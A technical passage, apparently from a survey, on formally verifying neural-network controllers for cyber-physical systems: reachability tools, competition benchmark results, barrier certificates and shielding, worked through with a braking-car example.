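For the braking command at second 1, the degree-1 polynomial uses the values 4 and 8 at the two ends of the range and is wrong by up to 1.87. The degree-2 polynomial adds the value 7.75 at the midpoint, which reduces the largest error to 1.00. With more inputs, the evenly spaced points form a grid, so degree 3 in each of twelve inputs would require 4¹², or nearly 17 million, evaluations. *ReachNN* leaves tighter error bounds and systems with many dimensions to future work.

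### Turning the network into a differential equation

Sherlock and ReachNN approximate the network before they combine it with the plant. In *Verisig*, Ivanov and Weimer (2018) instead rewrote the network in a form that existing reachability tools could already handle. They used the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth activation function that rises from 0 to 1. For a fixed weighted sum x, let g(t) = σ(xt). Then

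g' = x · g(1 − g), g(0) = ½, g(1) = σ(x).

Solving this equation from a starting value of ½ over one unit of artificial time therefore gives a neuron's output. All neurons in a layer evolve simultaneously, and the system then switches to the next layer while the plant's state stays fixed. The network becomes a hybrid system that Flow* can analyse together with the plant. The rewriting is exact, so all the looseness comes from Flow*'s enclosures.

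The same approach works for tanh, another smooth function, but not for ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The extra equations also make verification slow. Tran and colleagues report that Verisig took an average of 1,690 seconds per property for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and a controller with only 40 neurons.

### Quadratic constraints

Hu and colleagues describe each ReLU by constraints instead of following its on-off cases. The output y equals max(0, x) exactly when

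y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy.

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or x, and the other two select the larger. They add a constraint for each pair of neurons in the same layer:

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ)

This means two neurons' outputs can't differ by more than their weighted sums do. This limit preserves some of the relationship between neurons that would be lost if each neuron's range were tracked separately.

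Reach-SDP combines all these constraints into one weighted sum and searches for weights for which the sum guarantees that the next state lies inside a shape of a chosen type. This search is a semidefinite program, an extension of linear programming to unknown matrices. An optimiser can solve it without going through the on-off combinations, and it makes the enclosing shape as small as the combined constraint permits. However, the combined constraint also allows some outputs that the network never produces.

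The shape can be a polytope or an ellipsoid. Polytopes can be very tight if the user chooses good directions for their faces, but this is hard in many dimensions, so Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids there. They treat the limits of a brake or motor as two additional ReLU layers, much as the braking car's two neurons keep its braking between 0 and 8 m/s². The method requires a linear plant. They used it to certify that a quadrotor, controlled by a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller, reaches its goal and respects its constraints within a finite time.

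### What the tools proved around 2019

Sherlock, Verisig and NNV took part in the 2019 competition, which had five benchmarks. The table also includes NNV's separate cruise-control experiment and Verisig's quadrotor result.

| Tool | System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock | Cart on a spring with a rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 s | 19 s |
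| Sherlock | Simple car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 329 s |
| NNV | Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3,052 s for ten intervals |
| Verisig | Quadrotor | 12 | 40 | 30 control steps | 1,690 s per property |
| Verisig | Pole on a moving cart | 4 | 72 | 0.5 s | 947 s for each of 100 parts |

All of these attempts produced proofs, but often for very small starting sets. In the simple-car benchmark, each position coordinate varies by only 0.05 and the heading by 0.01 radians. The times come from different computers and different systems, so they cannot be used to rank the tools.

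The cart-pole was the hardest benchmark. Its controller always pushes with full force, either left or right. Whenever the current set contains states that lead to different pushes, the analysis has to follow both, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Verisig took about 26 hours of computing in total to cover half a second for one hundredth of the starting states. The other two tools had no results. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues concluded that no feasible method yet existed for hybrid systems with neural controllers.

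NNV also failed on a benchmark with only three state variables, because its plant analysis kept splitting the set until it ran out of memory. It had no result on the simple car, which has two control inputs, because its version at the time allowed only one. Verisig had no results on the three benchmarks proposed with Sherlock. The benchmark controllers used ReLU, so Verisig's developers had retrained the networks with tanh for the cruise-control and cart-pole problems.

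### Collision avoidance in the closed loop

The proofs about ACAS Xu's networks covered the advisories but not the aircraft's motion. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2021) describe a small, related closed-loop problem in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*. VerticalCAS advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons.

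In the benchmark, the drone's counterpart is a piloted aircraft that starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds. At each step, the tool must find the advisory that scores best throughout the current set of states and then move the aircraft accordingly. For most advisories, the pilot may respond with any of three accelerations.

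Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The tools simplified the problem by having the pilot always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer together. With the middle choice, they proved the requirement for the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. With the unfavourable choice, only the slowest descent passed. Each analysis took less than half a second.

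A violation under either assumption is also a violation of the original problem, but a proof under either does not cover a pilot who varies the response. The slowest descent has therefore not been proved safe for every pilot.

Some of the violations also provide no information about the networks, because no advisory could have prevented them. An aircraft that is 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 28.5 feet per second will be only about 93 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity. If the aircraft is initially descending at 25.5 feet per second, the distance will be about 99.5 feet.

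They are not near-collisions either, because the benchmark starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and checks only the first ten seconds. The result at 22.5 feet per second is more informative, because in that case the aircraft's safety depends on how the pilot follows the advice.

### The competition in 2026

Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks in 2026, and none of the four had competed in 2019. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, encloses networks with polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of the network verifier α,β-CROWN with Flow*'s Taylor models. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. immrax, from Georgia Tech, uses intervals and polytopes and can run on graphics processors. NNV still took part in 2025, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

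There is some continuity despite the change of names. In 2019, NNV already used CORA to analyze nonlinear plants, and Sherlock and Verisig used Flow* for the same purpose. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof in 2026, for the three tools that attempted most of the benchmarks.

| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
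| Simple car | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |
| CartPole | 4 | 227.2, for a smaller starting set | Not proved | No result |

Some older problems have become much faster to solve. Sherlock took 329 seconds on the simple car in 2019, and the 2026 tools took 7 to 11. On cruise control, NNV took about 51 minutes in total for its ten intervals. In 2026, checking the same requirement over the same range of starting states, with a controller of the same size, took about three seconds or less. Better hardware explains part of the difference, but the thousandfold speedup on cruise control is too large for hardware alone.

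The quadrotor has a controller with three layers of 64 neurons and must settle at a set altitude within five seconds. CORA took about half a minute, while CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it divided the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only after shrinking each uncertain starting range to a hundredth of its width, although simulations suggested that the controller met it on the full set.

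The docking problem remains unsolved. For 40 seconds, a spacecraft approaching another must obey a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set also leaves very little margin, since at its closest and fastest corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. Even a slightly loose enclosure therefore overlaps the unsafe states almost immediately. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, they obtained a proof in 7.5 seconds.

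CartPole, a newer version of the pole on a cart, is difficult for another reason, the number of control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the pole and cart must be almost perfectly still from second 8 to second 10, so a full analysis passes through the network 500 times and can lose precision each time. CORA proved the requirement only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume.

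The two navigation controllers show that training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the standard one was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the robust one on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard controller and about 2 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

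The advantage appeared with all three tools, so it probably isn't an artefact of one method, although the benchmark contains only one pair of networks. Training for robustness also doesn't guarantee that a controller meets its requirement. In another benchmark, which has two controllers for a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller labelled "less robust" met its requirement and found that the one labelled "more robust" violated its own, stricter requirement.

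A result can also depend on how the model represents the controller's timing. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that this model meets the requirement. The tool immrax can analyse only a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same controller violates the requirement. Both results are correct for their own timing models, so an engineer who used the wrong model could get a valid proof that does not apply to the real controller.

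The size of the controllers has barely changed. In both the 2019 and 2026 reports, no benchmark network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The 2026 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, with essentially the same outcomes. The main improvement was in the speed of JuliaReach, which completed one double-pendulum proof in 14 minutes, down from 40. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks and more complicated plants, but several existing benchmarks still lack a complete proof.

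## Barrier certificates and simpler substitutes for the network

A reachability proof ends at its horizon. To prove a system safe for unlimited time, an analyst can look for a function B of the state that no run can carry from negative to positive. B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state x.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B decreases as the system moves. In symbols, ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0, where x' = f(x) describes the plant and controller together and ∇B lists the slopes of B in each state variable.

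B changes continuously during a run, so it would have to rise through 0 for the run to get from an allowed start to an unsafe state. The third condition rules this out by making B fall whenever it equals 0. The argument holds for runs of any length and doesn't require computing them.

Finding B is the hard part. According to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, the method's inventors could find it for plants with polynomial equations by using sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. A network of sigmoid or tanh neurons is not a polynomial, and finding B for general nonlinear systems remains an open problem.

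### A certificate for the braking car

For the braking car, B can be built from the distance the car still travels under full braking. At speed v it covers v metres in the next second, then v − 8, then v − 16, until it stops. The total is

S(v) = v + max(0, v − 8) + max(0, v − 16) + …

and the function is

B(d, v) = 5 − d + S(v).

B is at most zero exactly when full braking would stop the car at least 5 m from the obstacle, so it is positive whenever the gap is already below 5 m. When the car starts 40 m from the obstacle at 16 to 19 m/s, B lies between −11 and −2.

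Time advances in whole seconds, so B could go from negative to positive without equalling zero. The third condition must therefore forbid any step that takes B from zero or less to a positive value. Full braking satisfies this condition, because in each second the gap and the remaining stopping distance both shrink by v, which leaves B constant. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form the recoverable set, from which some available action still keeps the car safe forever. Shields use such sets to decide when to override a network.

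The car's own network does not meet the condition. On the run from 18 m/s, B stays at −5 for two seconds and then rises by 2 every second while the car coasts. At a speed of 2 m/s, B goes from −1 at a gap of 8 m to 1 at a gap of 6 m. The car is still 6 m away then, but it will be 4 m away a second later however hard it brakes.

No other B would work, because no certificate can exist for a loop in which a real run from an allowed start fails. Any certificate would have to be at most zero at this start and positive at the 4 m gap, so some step in between would have to raise it above zero, which the certificate's conditions forbid.

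The same two neurons can solve the problem with different weights, chosen so that z = (5v − 2d + 10)/3. When the braking lies between its limits of 0 and 8, the speed one second later is exactly two-thirds of the distance then left to the 5 m line. At speeds up to 16 m/s, full braking takes at most 1.5v metres, so the car can still stop in time. If the car coasts, its speed is below two-thirds of the remaining distance, and if it brakes fully, B stays constant. These cases cover every step from the allowed starts, so B is a certificate for the new network. From 18 m/s, the gaps are 40, 22, 10.7, 6.9 and 5.6 m, and they approach 5 m without reaching it.

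### Guessing a certificate and checking it

Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, automated the search for loops with neural controllers. They look for a positive function W that decreases along the system's runs, then subtract a constant ℓ to get B = W − ℓ:

1. Simulate the loop from random starting states.
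2. Choose a formula for W with unknown coefficients. Use linear programming to find coefficients for which W is positive at every recorded state and falls from each state to the next.
3. Ask dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic over real numbers, for a state outside the starting set where W does not fall. If it finds one, simulate from there, add the new trace to the data and return to step 2.
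4. Otherwise, look for an ℓ such that W is at most ℓ on all starting states and above ℓ on all unsafe ones, and let dReal check both claims.

Linear programming is enough in step 2 because the recorded states are known numbers. Suppose W = a·x² + b·xy + c·y² and a run goes from (1, 2) to (0.8, 1.5). W changes from a + 2b + 4c to 0.64a + 1.2b + 2.25c, so requiring it to decrease gives 0.36a + 0.8b + 1.75c > 0. This is linear in a, b and c, no matter how complicated the network that produced the run is.

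Simulations can only suggest a candidate barrier certificate, and dReal must then prove it. dReal can handle exponentials and trigonometric functions, so the network may use smooth activation functions. If dReal reports that no state violates the condition, none exists. It may sometimes report a state that only nearly violates the condition, which adds a round but doesn't make the eventual proof wrong.

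The loop can also end without a result if the linear program has no solution or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. This can happen even when the system is safe, because the chosen formula may be too crude to prove it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that users of such methods have to work out for themselves whether a failed proof leads to a counterexample.

The test system was a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. Its state is its distance from the path and its angle to it. Runs start within 1 unit of the path and within about 11 degrees of its direction. A distance above 5 units or an angle of nearly 90 degrees is unsafe. The network has one hidden layer and outputs the steering. The times are averages over 30 experiments.

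| Neurons | Rounds to find W | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 55 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 746 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 643 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 153 |

Running time did not grow steadily with network size. At 300 and 500 neurons, a single dReal query took more than six minutes on average, which Tuncali and colleagues attribute to the solver's heuristics. A proof that covers unlimited time for a network of a thousand neurons was remarkable in 2018, but a plant with two state variables is about the easiest case, and they cautioned that they had not tried the method on real designs. In the model, the network also reacts continuously, and the single-pendulum benchmark showed that the result can differ for a controller that acts in steps.

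### Learned Lyapunov functions

Control engineers have long used a related function, called a Lyapunov function, to prove stability, meaning that a system disturbed from its resting point stays near it and eventually returns. This function V is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run, like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, made V itself a neural network and trained it together with the controller. Training minimises the average, over sampled states x, of

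max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V'(x)) + V(0)²,

where V' is the rate at which V changes along a run. Each term is zero if its condition holds. After training, dReal searches for states where V is not positive or not decreasing, leaving out a tiny ball around the resting point for numerical reasons. Any state it finds joins the training data.

A stable system can still be unsafe, because it can move far from its equilibrium before it returns. Chang and colleagues therefore also compute a region of attraction, a set {V ≤ β} that lies inside the checked domain and that no run leaves. If this set contains all allowed initial states and no unsafe states, V − β is a barrier certificate.

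For an inverted pendulum, the conditions provably hold for all states within a distance of 6 of the upright position. The sum-of-squares method gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Across the examples, the regions were 300% to 600% larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard controller designed from a linear approximation.

However, almost all the controllers were linear functions that started out as such regulators. The results mainly show that a network can be a good certificate, rather than that a neural controller can be certified. For two of the four benchmarks, a hovering ducted fan and a balancing robot, the team also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, which makes those proofs weaker. Checking also became much slower with more state variables. dReal took over 700 times as long for the balancing robot, which has four,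 as for the pendulum, which has two.

Later researchers removed some of these restrictions. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses an additional network to learn a plant whose equations are unknown. In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024), the plant model, the controller and the Lyapunov function are all networks.

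### Decision trees in place of the network

An engineer can also train a simpler controller to imitate the network, then verify that controller instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees this way in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A decision tree chooses an action by comparing one state variable at a time with a threshold, so a solver can handle it as a short list of linear cases.

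The VIPER algorithm runs the system with the current tree, records what the network would have done in each state the tree visited, adds these answers to the data and trains a new tree. It uses the network's estimates of future reward to include more training examples from states where the worst action would greatly reduce that reward. A tree for the braking car would therefore be trained more on short gaps at high speed than on an empty road. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while the older imitation method DAgger needed 7,967.

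The proofs were about smaller problems:

- In a toy version of Pong with a wall for an opponent, a tree with 31 nodes never loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within a fixed number of steps, and the argument then repeats without end.
- In the cart-pole problem, a tree with three nodes keeps the pole up for ten steps, in a linear approximation of the motion.
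- A different cart-pole tree is stable close to the upright position, in a polynomial approximation. Its teacher was a conventional optimal controller, because neither the original network nor its tree was stable.

The toy Pong proof failed at first. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so extracting the tree had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node and found that a slightly longer paddle also solved the problem. Each check took less than five seconds.

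The trees lost no reward on Pong or cart-pole. For the simulated running robot half-cheetah, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, about 4% less than the network's 4,189, but the team proved no properties of that tree. People also cannot read a tree this large. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that although a computer can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, people cannot follow a deep tree.

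### Short programs with a proof attached

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) replaced the network with short formulas. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, their tool produced the controller −12.05η − 5.87ω. The tool adjusts the coefficients at random, keeps changes that bring the formula's output closer to the network's actions, and heavily penalises unsafe states.

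The tool then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate for the formula. It can use sum-of-squares programming because the formula has replaced the network and the plant model is polynomial. If it finds no certificate, it halves the range of starting states and tries again. Once it succeeds, it picks a starting state that the certificate does not cover and finds another formula there. For one oscillator, it produced two formulas, 0.39x − 1.41y and 0.88x − 2.34y, and a rule for choosing between them. The search may never finish, but every program it returns comes with a proof for the model, which advances time in steps of 0.01 seconds.

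The user chooses the polynomial's highest degree. For a platoon of eight cars, which has 16 state variables, the computation took about three minutes with degree 2 and nine minutes with degree 4, but produced nothing within two hours with degree 8. For the pendulum, a polynomial of degree 2 was too simple to yield a certificate within two hours, while the computation with degree 4 took 23 seconds.

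Zhu and colleagues obtained proven programs for all 15 of their systems, apparently the same 15 from which Shi and colleagues later chose the eight for testing Synthify. The networks violated their requirements on eight of the 15 systems. The table compares the average number of steps each controller needed to settle. The network ran with the program overriding any unsafe actions.

| System | State variables | Unsafe runs of the network alone, out of 1,000 | Steps to settle, network with override | Steps to settle, program alone |
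|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 38.5 | 55.4 |

The program was slower on all 15 systems, by anything from about 3% on the motor to a factor of three and a half on the self-driving car. The braking car is an extreme example of the trade-off. B is a certificate for the one-line program "always brake at 8 m/s²", but a car that starts 100 m away at 10 m/s would stop 88 m short of the obstacle.

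Even when a short program is enough for safety, engineers may need a trained network to find it. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear formula directly for a pendulum with weak motors, and every attempt failed. When a trained network guided the search, their tool quickly found a formula that worked.

### Certificates and controllers trained together

Looking for a certificate after training can't fix an unsafe controller, such as the braking car's original network. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) is an early example of training the controller and certificate together, so that the controller's weights could change until a proof of safety existed.

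This has become an active field. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) still follows Chang and colleagues in training a controller and a Lyapunov network on counterexamples, but adds a second stage that enlarges the region of attraction. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a proof of contraction, meaning that any two runs draw closer together. This suits a robot that has to track a moving target instead of settling at one point.

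Checking certificates is still the limiting step. The same work on contraction describes exact checks as hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks, so it uses the bounds that network verifiers can compute quickly. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies such bounds to learned barrier functions.

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the need for a separate check. In ordinary training, a loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the sampled states. Their loss bounds the violation over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold throughout those sets. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables. However, it produces a certificate for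 a given system, so if that system has a run like the braking car's from 18 m/s, the loss can never reach zero.

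## Shielding: overriding unsafe actions while the system runs

The braking car's original network has no barrier certificate, but an engineer can still use it with a component that checks each braking command and replaces the unsafe ones. The safety proof then covers only this component and the plant, so it holds for a network of any size, even if the weights change during operation.

### The Simplex architecture

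Engineers used this idea before they used neural networks as controllers. In the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues, a complex controller with no safety proof normally runs the system, and a second controller, simple enough to prove safe, serves as a fallback. A decision module switches to the fallback if the complex controller's proposed action could lead to a state the fallback can't handle.

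*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 4 m/s and 2 m/s², that is 4 m, so the fallback can guarantee safety only if it takes over while every obstacle is more than 4 m away. The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states in which this guarantee holds.

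The decision module must reject any action that would take the system out of the recoverable region within one time step. It can check an action by simulating the step if the plant is deterministic, or by computing a reachable set if the plant is uncertain. Because the set covers only one step, its over-approximation error has little time to grow. A cruder method shrinks the recoverable region by the farthest the state can move in one step, and switches to the backup controller whenever the state leaves the smaller region, whatever the proposed action.

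In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. This is safe, but a rover that stops for good after one bad command can't finish its mission. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) still uses the same three parts, and suggests using reinforcement learning to produce the high-performance controller.

### The braking car with an override

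A shield replaces only the network's unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the network in control. For the braking car, it can use the function B, which is at most zero in the recoverable set. The shield computes the state that the network's command would produce one second later. If B is positive in that state, the shield instead brakes just hard enough that B will be zero one second later.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Network's braking (m/s²) | B one second later under that braking | Braking applied (m/s²) |
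|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 18 | 8 | −5 | 8 |
| 1 | 22 | 10 | 8 | −5 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shield acts twice, and the car stops exactly 5 m from the obstacle. A Simplex decision module would also intervene at a gap of 8 m, but it would switch to full braking and stop the car 6 m from the obstacle. Simplex leaves a larger margin in this example, but the shield changes the network's behaviour less. A car that starts 40 m away at 20 m/s is already outside the recoverable set, so neither method can keep it safe.

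### Computing the allowed actions as a game

For most systems, nobody can write down B by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield automatically from a finite model. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after each change.

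The method has five steps:

1. Describe the environment by an abstraction, a finite-state model that allows everything the real environment can do. For the tank, it tracks the water level.
2. Translate the requirement into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state if the run violates the requirement. For the tank, it remembers how recently the valve changed position.
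3. Combine the two into a game. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the abstraction allows, such as a new water level, and the controller then chooses an action. The controller wins if the automaton never enters its error state.
4. Compute the winning region, which contains all states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. Start with all states that are safe at present, remove those from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeat until no more states drop out.
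5. Allow an action only if it keeps the game in the winning region.

In the braking car example, a gap of 6 m at 3 m/s meets the requirement now, but the next gap will be 3 m however hard the car brakes, so the first pass removes this state. From a gap of 17 m at 11 m/s, the car will be 6 m away one second later and still moving at 3 m/s or more, so the second pass removes that state too. When a pass removes no more states, the states with B ≤ 0 remain.

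The game for the water tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. Below 4 litres, the shield prevents an open valve from being closed, since three seconds without inflow could empty the tank.

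Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the requirement and interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, after it, some environment that fits the abstraction could cause a violation whatever the controller did next. The guarantee does not hold where the abstraction is wrong. If 3 litres per second flowed into the tank, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

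### Before or after the learner

The shield can be active during reinforcement learning, when the controller is still trying out actions and would otherwise cause accidents. Before each choice, a preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions. With the braking car 8 m away at 2 m/s, the list would contain every braking value from 1 to 8. This is equivalent to learning in an environment without the unsafe actions, so algorithms that converge to an optimal controller in ordinary environments still do so if the learner can observe the shield's internal state.

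A post-posed shield replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. It also works with a network already trained without a shield. During training, however, the designer has to decide how to update the learner when the shield replaces an action. Suppose the network proposes no braking, the shield brakes at 1 m/s², and the car earns a reward for staying at a safe distance. If the update credits that reward to the network's proposal, it does not discourage the network from proposing the same action again. If the update penalizes the proposal instead, the network may learn to avoid it, but this is not guaranteed. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

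They also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The learner can then update its estimates for all the rejected actions at once.

| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid | Hitting walls, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | No violations and faster learning |
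| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid | Hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations, and the best path with one variant |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | 2 s | No crashes and faster learning, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, or changing the valve too soon | Under 1 s | Same final performance, reached much sooner |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without divers | Not reported | No violations, with no change in performance |

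On the larger grid, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Learners that submitted a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths, so penalising unsafe proposals can keep a learner from finding the best one.

These results show that a shield need not slow learning, and that an unshielded learner may still be unsafe when training ends. They are weaker evidence about real vehicles. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a world of 480 by 480 pixels, and its shield needed only information about which side had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shields for the grids used exact models of the environment.

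### What a network learns behind a shield

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance an inverted pendulum. In one, the fallback replaced every unrecoverable action, and the learner trained on the replacement. In the other, the learner trained on its own unrecoverable action with a large penalty, and the fallback then ended the attempt safely. They used each method with two learning algorithms, for a million time steps each, and tested every network from the same 1,000 random starts. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

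Penalties worked less well in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), which trained controllers to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielding improved performance during training in all cases. In most experiments, however, controllers trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than controllers that had never had one, even when the shielded controllers had been penalized for blocked actions.

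One possible reason for the difference is that Phan and colleagues ended the attempt at the first unrecoverable action, which also deprived the learner of all later rewards. The experiments also used very different systems, so neither result settles the question. An engineer should probably not switch off a shield just because the network learned well with it on.

The Neural Simplex Architecture keeps the fallback controller and retrains the network when the network makes a mistake. While the fallback controls the plant, the network runs in "shadow mode". It proposes an action at each step, and a simulation predicts what that action would have done. The learner receives a penalty if the action was unrecoverable and a performance reward otherwise.

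The decision module can then return control to the network. In the pendulum and artificial pancreas studies, it simulated the network for several steps and switched back if none of the network's actions would trigger the fallback again. In the rover study, it waited until the rover was far enough from the switching boundary. A poorly chosen condition for switching back can cause frequent switching but doesn't endanger the plant, because the decision module keeps checking every action.

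*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) compares shadow mode with retraining on the fallback's actions and prefers the latter because it needs no simulation. Phan and colleagues avoided training on the fallback's actions because a network that imitates the fallback may perform worse. Their pendulum result is also evidence against training on those actions from the beginning, but the 2022 design starts with a trained network and retrains it on its original data as well as the fallback's actions.

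### Proved models and monitors

Finite abstractions are poorly suited to plants with continuous motion. Justified speculative control (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from equations of motion instead. It uses a theorem prover to show that certain actions keep the modelled system safe. During operation, monitors compare the real system with the model.

The braking car's model predicts that the gap shrinks by v metres each second. A car travelling at 18 m/s with a gap of 40 m should therefore measure 22 m one second later. If it measures 20 m, the obstacle may be moving, and the proof no longer applies. As long as the monitors detect no mismatch, the learner may choose any of the actions proved safe, and the method's central result is that the system remains safe while it learns. After a mismatch, the learner may try other actions, but without that guarantee.

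Könighofer and colleagues note that in a later version, the designers verify several models in advance and the system selects among them as data comes in. Both versions work only with state descriptions written by hand. Researchers later trained a separate component to find the safety-critical objects in images.

### Barrier-function filters

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, correct the learner's action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. They describe the safe set by a function h that is zero or more inside it. The filter looks for the smallest correction for which

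h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state),

where η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1, the state may go straight to the edge of the safe set. At smaller values, it has to slow down as it gets close.

For the braking car, take h = −B, the margin in metres by which full braking would stop the car short of the 5 m line. At η = 1, the filter behaves exactly like the shield in the table. At η = 0.5, the margin may shrink by at most half each second. When the car is 10 m away and moving at 2 m/s, the margin is 3 m, and coasting would cut it to 1 m, below the 1.5 m allowed. The filter therefore brakes at 0.5 m/s², one second before the shield would have acted, then at 0.75 and 0.375 m/s², and the car approaches the 5 m line without reaching it.

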